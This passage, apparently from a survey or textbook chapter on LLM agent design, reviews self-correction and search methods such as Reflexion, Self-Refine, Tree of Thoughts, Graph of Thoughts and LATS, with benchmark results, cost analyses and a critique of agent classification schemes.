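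On HotpotQA, the agent kept trying until it had failed a question three times in a row. Retrying without notes fixed none of the questions the baseline had first missed. On HumanEval, the model wrote up to six tests for each function, and the host ran them.

Another experiment, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, measured the effects of the tests and the notes separately. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and so did GPT-4 with tests but no notes. With notes but no tests it solved 52%, because it kept editing code that was already correct. With both it solved 68%. The last two results each differ from GPT-4 alone by only four problems, so the experiment is suggestive at best. The quality of the tests also mattered. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion did worse than GPT-4 alone (77.1% against 80.1%). On that set, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests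 were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

Reflexion didn't help on the shopping benchmark WebShop. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving and its notes weren't useful.

### Self-Refine

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it without outside feedback. The prompt for each rewrite includes all the earlier drafts and criticisms. The cycle ends after four rounds, or sooner if the criticism includes a signal to stop. Nothing outside the model changes, so there is no environment to reset.

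The gains were largest where quality was a matter of taste or where a draft could easily leave something out. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined chat replies to its original ones 74.6% of the time. Its score rose from 15% to 45% when it had to write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only from 92.9% to 93.1% on school mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematical answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain on mathematics was more than 5% when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

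### The objection to self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that many reported gains from self-correction relied on information that a real system wouldn't have. They had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. In one version, the process stopped once the model's answer matched the correct one, so the model could not change an answer that was already right. In the other, the model decided for itself when to stop.

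| Model and benchmark | First answer | Review with the correct answer as a stopping signal | Two reviews without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The common-sense questions are multiple choice, so a "wrong" signal also removes one option. That would help even a model that was guessing.

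Huang and colleagues also compared methods that use the same number of model calls. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated each mathematics problem, producing nine responses in total, scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. A weak first prompt can also exaggerate the benefit of refinement. Self-Refine's original prompt for the concept-writing task didn't clearly ask for all the concepts, but its criticism step checked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues clearly asked for all the concepts in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and refining it lowered the score to 75.1%.

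This objection undermines Reflexion's HotpotQA result, which depended on access to the correct answers. It doesn't apply to the HumanEval result in the same way, because running a test gives the model information it didn't have. Huang and colleagues recommend using such feedback.

### Evidence from newer models

Later work mostly asks when revision helps. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for this. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and *h* is the share of right answers that it breaks, then

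change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

Revision therefore helps only if *a* is below *r*/(*r* + *h*). On yes-or-no questions about a passage, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke 5.4% of its right ones, which puts the threshold at about 87%. It answered 89% of the questions correctly on the first attempt, so revision lowered its accuracy, repairing 122 answers and breaking 159. The more accurate a model's first answers are, the smaller the share of right answers it has to break for revision to do harm. Across 29 open-weight models and three benchmarks, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-benchmark combinations.

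*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern. On HotpotQA questions that people rated easy, prompting the model to reflect helped only when most of its sampled answers were wrong. On hard questions, it did harm only when all the sampled answers were already right.

The strongest reply to Huang and colleagues concerns tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a formula. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. On expert-level exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of all its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a vote over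 the same number of calls, so that part of the objection remains unanswered.

Models may also be able to correct errors that they let pass in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 models without reasoning training by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The models reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the mistake was in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake closed most of the gap. But these mistakes were planted, and models caught only 4–11% of the errors they had made on their own, even when those errors appeared in someone else's message.

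Evidence so far is mixed on whether reasoning models, which are trained to check their work before answering, are better at revising. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after reaching a first candidate answer to mathematics problems. More than 90% of these later passages kept the same answer or gave another correct one, and final accuracy was only 1.4 to 3.5 points higher than that of the first candidate. In *FoE* (2026), reasoning models that received a hint about an error genuinely corrected it 67.1% of the time in their first solution, but false corrections and refusals were more common in later solutions.

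Open-ended tasks are harder still. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight models, including OpenAI's o3, write trick questions that had to meet explicit rules, then revise the ones that failed. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Of the revisions that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the original. The reasoning models improved no more than the others.

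### Notes compared with plain retries

A system that gets several attempts will usually beat one that gets a single attempt, with or without notes on earlier attempts. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* that Reflexion raised GPT-4o from 89% to 98% on ALFWorld and DeepSeek-R1 from 44% to 55% on HotpotQA. They compared Reflexion with ReAct, not with repeated ReAct, so these figures don't separate the effect of the notes from that of trying again.

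*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) made that separation. All methods shared a first trial and could make up to six in total. MiniWoB is a collection of small tasks on simulated web pages. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | 87.3 | 88.9 |
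| GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | 82.5 | 85.9 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | 82.5 | 81.2 |

Reflexion helped two of the models and hurt the third. The only large change was a 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano. All three are light versions of their model families, and a stronger model might write better notes.

The same team reran Reflexion's older benchmarks with GPT-4o mini. On HotpotQA, plain retries raised the score from 36% to 50% over five trials, and Reflexion reached 49%. This contradicts the 2023 finding that retries without notes fixed nothing. If each trial had an independent 36% chance of success, five trials would solve 89% of the questions, so the model must keep failing on many of the same ones.

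On ALFWorld, the agent solved 76.1% of tasks with its notes always in the prompt and 74.6% with plain retries, which had no notes. It solved 15 tasks only with the notes and 13 only without them. When the host randomly omitted the notes a quarter of the time, the agent solved 81.3%. A note based on a wrong diagnosis can keep the agent on the wrong approach, while a fresh attempt may happen to find another. Bai and Miao's team therefore had a model divide the remaining trials among several strategies, which beat plain retries in all six settings by 1.6 to 17 points.

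Small code models show the same anchoring. According to *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), a model that sees its earlier program often writes nearly the same one again. Reflection reduced this copying, but with a 1.5-billion-parameter model it still scored 6.1 points below fresh attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored about the same, though reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

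### What a second trial assumes

When the bridge agent reads a page about the wrong bridge and searches again, it is iterating within a trial. It keeps its whole history, its earlier actions stay in effect, and no one needs to judge the attempt. An agent iterates across trials when its attempt is judged to have failed and it starts over with only the notes. Reflexion with a ReAct actor does both. If the actor answers in a single pass instead, the repeated trials make the system multi-step.

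A model can learn to recover in both ways. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on failed runs in simulated software. For some examples, they restored the software to its state just before the first mistake and had the model continue. For failures that began with a bad plan, they reset the software to the start. They kept only the attempts that succeeded. Both methods need saved states, which a simulator can provide but most live services can't.

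A second trial needs less than that, because the agent only has to return to the start. LATS, which borrows Reflexion's notes, also returns to points along the way. Resetting is easy for the bridge system, which only reads pages, and for a coding agent working on a copy of a project, but impossible once an agent has sent an email. The reset must also restore the same situation, or the notes may be out of date. In one of Shinn and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the useful part of the note was the lamp's location on desk 1, which would not help in a room with different furniture.

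The system must also be able to detect the failure. The evaluator in the bridge example could reject 36 only because it had the right answer, which a user asking the question wouldn't have. A developer could instead write a rule that the page used for Bridge A's opening year must mention a replacement, which would catch this mistake. Otherwise the model has to judge its own answer, and it may accept 36 as a plausible gap between two bridges' opening years, in which case the second trial never starts.

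## Search over trees and graphs of partial solutions

An agent that uses Reflexion starts every trial from the beginning, even if only the last step of the previous trial went wrong. A search method can return to an intermediate step instead, because it keeps several partial solutions, scores them and continues from the best. The usual examples, all from 2023, are Tree of Thoughts, which searches over pieces of reasoning; Graph of Thoughts, which can also merge them; and Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which searches over actions in an environment. All three were tested mainly on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and newer models now do much of this exploring without an external search program.

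### Tree of Thoughts

A model that writes a solution from left to right commits to a first step before it can tell where that step leads. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides the solution into "thoughts". A thought is an intermediate piece of text, such as a line of arithmetic, a word in a crossword or a plan for an essay. It is small enough for the model to produce several different versions and large enough for it to judge how promising each one is. The question is the root of a tree, and each node, or state, contains the question and all the thoughts on the path to it.

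In the breadth-first version, the host repeats three operations for a fixed number of rounds:

1. For each state it has kept, it asks the model for possible next thoughts.
2. It asks the model to rate each new state, or to compare several and vote for one.
3. It keeps the *b* best states and discards the rest.

The model then writes the answer from the best remaining state. The depth-first version follows the most promising thought until the solution is complete or the rating falls below a threshold, then backtracks to the previous state and tries another thought.

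One test was the Game of 24, in which the player must use each of the four numbers once. A thought is one equation, which replaces two numbers with their result, so every puzzle takes three rounds. The table shows part of a search for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, with the ratings an accurate evaluator would give.

| Round | Thought | Numbers left | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Sure, since (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 |
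| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Sure, since 6 × (13 − 9) = 24 |
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Impossible |
| 2, after 13 − 9 = 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | Sure |
| 2, after 13 − 9 = 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | Impossible |
| 3 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | Solved |

Yao and colleagues kept five states per round and sampled each rating three times. The first of the three rounds needs one proposal, because the root is the only state, and the other two need five each, for a total of 11. If each proposal lists eight thoughts, the search rates 88 thoughts three times each. That makes 264 ratings, or 275 model outputs including the proposals, before the final answer, compared with one output for chain-of-thought prompting. In general, *T* rounds with *b* states kept per round, *k* thoughts per proposal and *v* ratings per thought need (1 + *b*(*T* − 1)) × (1 + *kv*) outputs. The ratings in a round don't depend on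 each other, so the longest chain of dependent calls has only six, a proposal and a rating in each round.

The team tested GPT-4 on 100 of the harder puzzles from a games website:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains of thought | 9.0% |
| Up to ten revisions, with a signal when the answer is wrong | 27% |
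| Any of 100 direct answers correct | 33% |
| Any of 100 chains of thought correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one state | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five states | 74% |

About 60% of the chains of thought had already failed after the first equation, which explains why discarding bad first steps helps. The 49% figure depends on a checker that picks the correct answer out of 100, and Tree of Thoughts did not have one. A real system could have one for this game, though, because a few lines of code can check an equation.

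Tree of Thoughts cost $0.74 per puzzle, compared with $0.47 for the 100 chains. GPT-4's list price at the time was $0.03 per thousand prompt tokens and $0.06 per thousand generated tokens. At those prices, the reported token counts match the reported cost of the chains but give only about $0.37 for Tree of Thoughts, so its reported prompt token count is probably too low.

The quality of the proposals mattered more than the quality of the ratings. The search solved 19% of the puzzles when GPT-3.5 both proposed and rated, 64% when GPT-4 proposed and GPT-3.5 rated, and 31% when GPT-3.5 proposed and GPT-4 rated.

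Ratings caused more trouble in the second test, 20 small crosswords, for which the team used the depth-first version. It got 60% of the words right, compared with 15.6% for a chain of thought and 20% for a version that couldn't backtrack. But GPT-4 sometimes mistook a rare word, such as "agend", for a misspelling and rated a correct partial grid as impossible, so the search abandoned it. Without this pruning, the search reached the full solution of four crosswords, three of which the normal version had not solved within its 100 steps.

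Tree of Thoughts did little for tasks that GPT-4 already handled well. On 100 school mathematics questions, it raised accuracy from 86% to 90%. In a creative writing test, GPT-4 rated its passages 7.56 out of 10 on average. Direct drafts averaged 6.19, but they reached 7.67 after the model revised them a few times, which is a much simpler procedure.

### Graph of Thoughts

A tree cannot combine two branches that each contain something useful. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by treating thoughts as the vertices of a directed graph. An edge runs from one thought to another if the prompt for the second contains the first. The host can generate several new thoughts from one, refine a thought by asking the model to improve it, or aggregate several thoughts into one. A scoring function rates the results, and the host keeps the best.

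Merging branches lets the final answer draw on more of the thoughts the model generates. Suppose the model generates a tree of about a thousand thoughts, with each branching in two. The last thought on a branch can draw only on the ten or so thoughts above it. If the host merges the branches in pairs until one thought is left, that thought can draw on nearly all the others, while the longest chain of dependent calls stays short.

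The main experiment was sorting lists of digits from 0 to 9. GPT-3.5 makes mistakes on long lists, mostly by losing or adding repeated digits, so the host splits the list, has the model sort each part several times, keeps the best version of each part, and has the model merge the sorted parts. The error score is the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order plus the number of missing or extra digits. If the input is 3, 1, 3, 0, 2, 1 and the output is 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, every neighbouring pair is in order but one 1 is missing, so the error is 1.

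When sorting lists of 128 digits, Graph of Thoughts had a median error about 62% lower than Tree of Thoughts and cost over 31% less. Compared with a cheaper Tree of Thoughts configuration, its median error was about 69% lower at 128 digits and 61% lower at 64, but hardly different at 32. Both search methods cost much more than a single prompt.

Developers have no practical reason to sort digits with a language model, since one line of code does it perfectly. The task suits an experiment because code can also score every partial result exactly. That makes the search easier than in crosswords, where the model rated the partial solutions. The 62% figure is therefore weak evidence about tasks that a developer can't divide so cleanly or score so reliably.

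In Graph of Thoughts, the developer writes a graph of operations once for each type of task, before execution starts. This graph lists the steps, for example "split, sort each part, keep the best, merge", and their dependencies. The graph reasoning state contains the thoughts the model has produced so far, with their scores, and grows during the run. In Yue and colleagues' terms, the operations graph is the template and the reasoning state is closer to a trace. Graph of Thoughts is a borderline case between a static and a dynamic path because every list of 128 digits goes through the same operations, but the scores determine which thoughts survive.

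### Language Agent Tree Search

Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts, as tested, use no tools, so they can only rearrange what the model already knows. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, applied search to ReAct's loop of thoughts, actions and observations. A node in LATS contains the question and all the actions and observations so far. The search algorithm is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which programs for the board game Go had made well known, and it repeats six operations:

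1. **Selection.** The host starts at the root and moves from parent to child until it reaches a node without children. At each level it picks the child *s* of parent *p* with the highest value of

   UCT(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + *w* √(ln *N*(*p*) / *N*(*s*))

   where *V* is the node's estimated value, *N* is the number of visits to a node, and *w* sets how much the search favours nodes it has rarely visited.
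2. **Expansion.** The model samples several possible actions (five in most tests). The host runs each one and stores the result as a new node.
3. **Evaluation.** Each new node gets the value *V* = λ·LM + (1 − λ)·SC. LM is the model's own rating of the node after the observation has arrived, and SC is higher for actions that the model sampled more often.
4. **Simulation.** The search continues from the best new node in the same way until the attempt ends. If the attempt succeeds, the whole search stops.
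5. **Backpropagation.** The host updates every node on the path with the reward *r*. The new value is (*V*(*N* − 1) + *r*)/*N*, where *N* includes the latest visit, so it is a running average.
6. **Reflection.** After a failure, the model writes a note on what went wrong, as in Reflexion, and later prompts include it.

The selection rule favors children with high values and children with few visits. Suppose *w* is 1 and the parent has had ten visits. One child has a value of 0.7 and seven visits, and another has a value of 0.5 and two visits. Their scores are 0.7 + 0.57 = 1.27 and 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the search tries the second child despite its lower value. If the attempt from there earns a reward of 1, that child's value rises to (0.5 × 2 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

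In the bridge system, the five candidate first actions might be differently worded searches. If one of them leads to a page about the wrong Bridge A, the model can rate that node low, and the search continues from another node. An ordinary loop would keep the wrong page in its history until the end.

The table gives the share of tasks solved, in percent. MBPP and HumanEval are the Python benchmarks from the Reflexion tests.

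| Benchmark and model | ReAct | Best of many ReAct runs | Reflexion | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 | 32 | 38 | 51 | 63 |
| WebShop, GPT-3.5 | 28 | 32 | 35 | 38 |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | – | 70.0 | 81.1 |
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 | 56.9 | – | 68.1 | 83.8 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4 | – | – | 91.0 | 92.7 |

The HotpotQA result is open to Huang and colleagues' objection, because the environment told the system whether each answer was correct and the search could continue for up to 50 attempts. The comparison with 50 plain ReAct runs is still informative, because those runs had the same advantage and reached only 38%. The programming results are sounder, since the feedback came from tests the model wrote. With GPT-4, however, the system solved fewer than three more of the 164 HumanEval problems than Reflexion did, and its lead on WebShop's 50 instructions was one or two tasks.

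Removing the model's ratings from LATS lowered its HotpotQA score the most, from 63% to 37%. Replacing the Monte Carlo algorithm with a simple depth-first search lowered it to 42%, and leaving out the notes lowered it to 58%.

LATS expanded about 67 nodes and used about 173,000 tokens, on average, for each question it solved. In the ReWOO comparison, which also used GPT-3.5, the ReAct loop used fewer than 10,000 tokens per HotpotQA question. Zhou and colleagues recommend LATS for hard tasks, such as programming, where accuracy matters more than efficiency.

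### Undoing text and undoing actions

Returning to an earlier point in a text is easy because the host can send the model the earlier text again, and the discarded branch has no effect. Prompt caching also reduces the computation needed to process an opening that several branches share.

To go back after an action, a search must also restore the environment, and LATS runs every action it samples, including those it later abandons. Zhou and colleagues say the method assumes that the environment can be reverted, and argue that this is true of many environments, including code workspaces and simulated shops. But if the five sampled actions were five versions of an email to a customer, the customer would receive all five. A search system that works with live services must either restrict its branches to actions without lasting effects or compare the candidates before it runs any.

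A search can also fail by pruning every state that leads to a correct solution. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that no amount of further computing will then find one. They regard pruning as safe only if the test is sound, meaning that it never rejects a state from which success is still possible. For the Game of 24, a programmer could write a sound test, because code can try every remaining combination. A model may rate a state "impossible" when it can still lead to a solution, as the "agend" example showed.

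Widening the search also does not reliably make up for poor ratings. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) cites evidence that gains from a wider search level off, and a 2026 result that a wider search can do harm if the ratings are noisy. This can happen because each additional wrong candidate is another chance for a wrong answer to be rated above the right one. In a simple model where each wrong candidate independently has a 5% chance of getting a higher rating than the right one, the chance that at least one does so is about 40% with ten wrong candidates and about 92% with 50.

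Much of the extra width also goes to duplicate states. In the Game of 24 example, computing 13 − 9 and 10 − 4 in either order leaves the numbers 4 and 6. Several recent methods reduce computation by merging or dropping states that are nearly the same. This works only if the similarity test can distinguish states that look alike but lead to different results.

### Search within one model output

OpenAI and DeepSeek trained their models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, largely by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. These chains can include checks, changes of approach and returns to an earlier step. On the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, a reasoning model might subtract 9 from 13, try 4 + 4, reject it because 8 and 10 can't make 24, and go back to 10 − 4, all in one response. The model writes out the tree as text in a single call, and no host program stores or ranks the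 states. In Raj and colleagues' scheme, exploration that used to make a system multi-step and host-orchestrated can now take place within a single-step system.

In their survey of work up to August 2026, Xia and colleagues conclude that models trained to produce long chains of reasoning reach higher peak performance than models without this training that use sampling, tree search or repeated correction, particularly on olympiad-level problems. They warn that a strict ranking is hard to establish because implementations vary so much. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of where the search takes place, because the models that produce long chains had extra training.

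The new reasoning models are simpler for developers to use because they need no separate evaluator and tend to write more on harder problems without an explicit rule. But developers have less control over them. In Tree of Thoughts, the developer can roughly limit computation by setting the number of states to keep, whereas a reasoning model determines the length of its own chain and may write hundreds of tokens about 2 + 3. A reasoning model also has no competing branch to fall back on. If its chain starts from a misconception, it has to correct itself within the same text, and Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models seldom change their first candidate answer.

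Some of the strongest results come from combining long chains of reasoning with other methods. Google's Gemini Deep Think, which runs several such chains in parallel, reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each chain can explore and backtrack by itself, so there is less need for the surrounding program to divide the problem into thoughts.

### Spending extra effort selectively

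Tree of Thoughts expands the same number of states in every round, whether the choice is easy or hard. Work from 2026 focuses on deciding where extra computation is worthwhile. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) first measured what happens without such a decision. Their browser agent ran on the open model gpt-oss-120b. At every step, the host sampled several candidate actions and ran only the most frequent one. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on simulated websites, and Online-Mind2Web has 300 on real ones.

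| Candidates per step | WebArena-Lite, solved | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web, solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

Using twenty candidates instead of one used about 19 times as many tokens and raised the score by four points on the first benchmark. On the second, the score fell by more than seven points, probably because the votes split among actions that meant the same thing but were worded differently. The figures for the second benchmark come from single runs, but the decline is steady across all four rows.

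The team then added an arbiter, a further model call that reads the candidates and picks one. A single arbiter call per step, with five candidates, raised the Online-Mind2Web score from 20.2% to 27.4%. But the arbiter sometimes overruled a correct choice that nearly all the candidates agreed on. Lee and colleagues therefore call it only when the candidates disagree. They measure disagreement by the margin between the two most frequent actions or by the entropy of the votes, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each action's share. If four of five candidates click "Checkout" and one goes back, the margin is 0.6 and the entropy 0.50. If the votes split 2–2–1, the margin is 0 and the entropy 1.05. An entropy threshold between these values would leave the first step to the vote and send the second to the arbiter. This method, called CATTS, improved on majority voting by up to 11.8% and used fewer tokens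 than sampling equally at every step. It also avoids having to undo actions, since the host runs only one per step.

A developer may instead have a fixed budget and want the search to use it well. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng et al., 2026) presents a tree search for agents that answer questions with search tools. One model both proposes and rates actions. Models tend to rate their own states too highly, so the prompt has the model rate how much the last action added rather than how good the state is. If the action added nothing, for example because it returned a page about the wrong bridge, the search tries a different one. If it added something, the search goes deeper, and once the value passes a threshold, the model writes an answer.

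The host picks the next node to expand at random, with probability proportional to *V*^(1/*r*), where *V* is the node's value and *r* is the share of the budget that remains. Suppose two nodes have values of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget, the better node has a 67% chance of selection. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4 and the chance rises to 94%, and with a tenth left it is 99.9%. The search thus explores widely at first and settles on the best branch as the budget runs out. On four question-answering benchmarks, this method with a small budget beat parallel sampling with four times the budget. But the budget counts tool calls and output tokens, not input tokens, which made up most of the cost in Bai and colleagues' study of coding agents, so the savings in money could be quite different.

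Both of these methods leave the rule for spending to the host. In *ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026), the model makes that decision. An orchestrating model reads the solutions collected so far and chooses either to start another solver, which sees only the original problem, or to stop and write the answer. The solvers return complete solutions, so the system never has to rate an unfinished one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, Qin and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers:

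| Method | HLE-Verified (expert exam questions) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.00 | 77.14 | 83.33 |
| Self-Refine, all rounds | 58.00 | 82.29 | 85.35 |
| ATLAS | 56.00 | 82.29 | 85.86 |
| ATLAS with a choice of solver models | 60.00 | 85.63 | 88.38 |

The basic version is about as accurate as Self-Refine with a fixed number of rounds but makes far fewer calls. On GPQA-Diamond, where a few agreeing answers were usually enough, it started only 2.14 solvers per question and cost $0.35 per question, compared with $1.59 on HLE-Verified. Letting the orchestrator choose among solver models added between two and four points, though part of that gain may come from the other models rather than from better decisions about when to stop. The method also needs a good orchestrator. When the smaller Claude Haiku was the orchestrator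 on GPQA-Diamond and Sonnet still solved the problems, the score was 82.83%, slightly below a single attempt by Sonnet.

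## Borderline systems and finer classifications

In November 2025, Raj and colleagues classified SWE-agent, which repairs software in a loop, one command at a time, as having a dynamic path. In the April 2026 version of their paper, they classified it as static and gave no reason for the change. They also removed WebGPT and LangChain from their list of static examples, leaving Haystack and LlamaIndex, and removed Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts from their list of dynamic examples, leaving Reflexion and LATS.

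Some of these cuts remove bad examples, since WebGPT chose its own browsing commands and developers can build both chains and agents with LangChain. The April version still lists LangChain as host-orchestrated, but it gives the static label to one LangChain program, which searches the web, shortens the pages with a summarising algorithm and calls a model once. Haystack and LlamaIndex kept the label, although they are libraries too. Removing Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts is harder to justify, because ordinary code picks the next step from scores in both. LATS is now the clearest example on the lists of code choosing steps this way.

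The introduction to the November version also mentions a "few-step" level, presumably between single-step and multi-step, but the classification never uses it. The April version has only the two levels. A middle level could have been useful because the multi-step category includes systems that run for very different lengths. The looped bridge script makes at most three tries and Self-Refine runs for at most four rounds, so a developer can work out the maximum number of calls for each. A coding agent, which is also multi-step, may run for hundreds of steps.

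### Why SWE-agent's path might count as static

The April version measures five workloads, and the tools they use suggest an explanation for SWE-agent's new label.

| Workload | Orchestrator | Path | Flow | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Model | Dynamic | Single-step | Calculator, calendar |
| ChemCrow | Model | Dynamic | Multi-step | Chemistry tools |
| SWE-agent | Model | Static | Multi-step | Command shell |
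| Retrieval pipeline (Haystack) | Host code | Static | Single-step | Document retrieval, web search |
| Web-search pipeline (LangChain) | Host code | Static | Single-step | Web search, summariser |

One of the paper's figures labels the SWE-agent workload "Mini-SWE-Agent", a simplified version whose only tool is the shell, which reads and writes files and runs programs. The original SWE-agent also had special commands for searching, viewing and editing. Every run of the simplified version alternates between model and shell until the model stops. ChemCrow, a chemistry agent with 18 specialist tools, could use any of them next, and Toolformer, a model trained to decide when to call a tool, may call none. All three labels make sense if the path is the order in which components run, regardless of what the model asks them to do.

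On this reading, the label depends on how the developer packages the tools. For example, the bridge agent could do the same work by typing commands in a shell instead of using its search engine, page reader and calculator.

| What counts as the path | Agent with three tools | Agent with only a shell |
|---|---|---|
| The alternation of model and tool | Same in every run | Same in every run |
| The names of the tools | Varies between runs | Same in every run |
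| The commands or arguments | Varies between runs | Varies between runs |
| The number of rounds | Varies between runs | Varies between runs |

If the path is defined as the sequence of tool names, replacing an agent's tools with a single shell turns a dynamic path into a static one, even though the model makes the same decisions from the same information. The rule in *AgentArmor* that control dependencies affect a tool's name and data dependencies affect its parameters has the same weakness, because in an agent with one tool, every decision about what to do next appears only in the parameters.

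The broad view of the path is reasonable for planning servers, because a scheduler can use SWE-agent's alternation to determine whether the next stage needs the GPU or the CPU. It is much less useful for predicting a bill or explaining a failure, since both depend on the commands and the number of rounds. It also conflicts with the April version's own definition, in which static-path agents have "deterministic tool invocations", because SWE-agent's tool invocations are far from deterministic.

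### Whether the three questions are independent

Raj and colleagues call their three classifications orthogonal, so a system's class in one shouldn't limit its class in the others. With two options each for orchestrator, path and flow, there would be eight possible combinations.

The April definitions make some of these hard to interpret. In a model-orchestrated system, the model decides whether to call a tool or give the final answer. On a static path, the orchestrator "is only responsible for communication" between components. Deciding whether to call a tool or finish is a choice between two paths, so a system can't strictly meet both definitions.

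A model-orchestrated static path could take at least two forms. A developer could write the sequence into the prompt, and the path would be static as long as the model followed it. A model could also pass each component's output to the next, but a few lines of code would do this more cheaply and reliably, and it would hardly matter whether the model or the code was the orchestrator. SWE-agent matches neither form, and its path counts as static only if the path excludes the model's decisions about which command to run and when to stop.

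Asking who chooses the next component is difficult on a fully static path, because nobody makes that choice during the run. The questions about orchestrator and path could therefore become one question with three answers: nothing is left to decide during the run (the Haystack pipeline), code decides from the results (Tree of Thoughts), or the model decides (ReAct). The original scheme groups the first two as host-orchestrated, although code that ranks partial solutions does a very different job from code that runs a fixed list of steps.

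Path and flow also overlap. If the number of rounds is part of the path, a system that repeats until a result is good enough can't have a static path, because nobody knows beforehand how often it will repeat. The looped bridge script and SWE-agent can be both static and multi-step only if the number of rounds isn't counted as part of the path.

The five workloads fill four of the eight combinations of orchestrator, path and flow. They would fill only three if SWE-agent were still dynamic, because it would then share a combination with ChemCrow. Both host-orchestrated workloads are static and single-step, while each model-orchestrated one is dynamic, multi-step or both. Because of this overlap, if the two groups behave differently, it is unclear whether the orchestrator, the path or the flow is responsible.

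### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's December 2024 article *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, which are run by predefined code, from agents, which direct themselves. In a blog post of the same name, Willison praises the article for stating a definition and keeping to it, since most people who use the word "agent" seem to assume that everyone shares their definition.

The distinction looks like the one between static and dynamic paths, but Anthropic's examples of workflows show that it is different. The article describes five patterns. Prompt chaining, routing and parallel calls are familiar from fixed pipelines. The other two leave more to the model:

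- In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a central model divides the task, gives the parts to other model calls and combines their results. The developer doesn't define the parts. In a coding task, the model may decide how many files need changes and what each change should be.
- In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one model call writes a response and another criticises it, in a loop. For a complex search task, the evaluator decides whether the system should search again.

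A system is a workflow if the developer's code sets its stages, such as divide, delegate and combine, even if a model invents some of its parts for the task and determines its length. Agents have no such stages and are typically, in Anthropic's words, "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". A plain retrieval pipeline is neither a workflow nor an agent. Anthropic treats retrieval as an addition to a single model call, and says such a call is enough for many applications.

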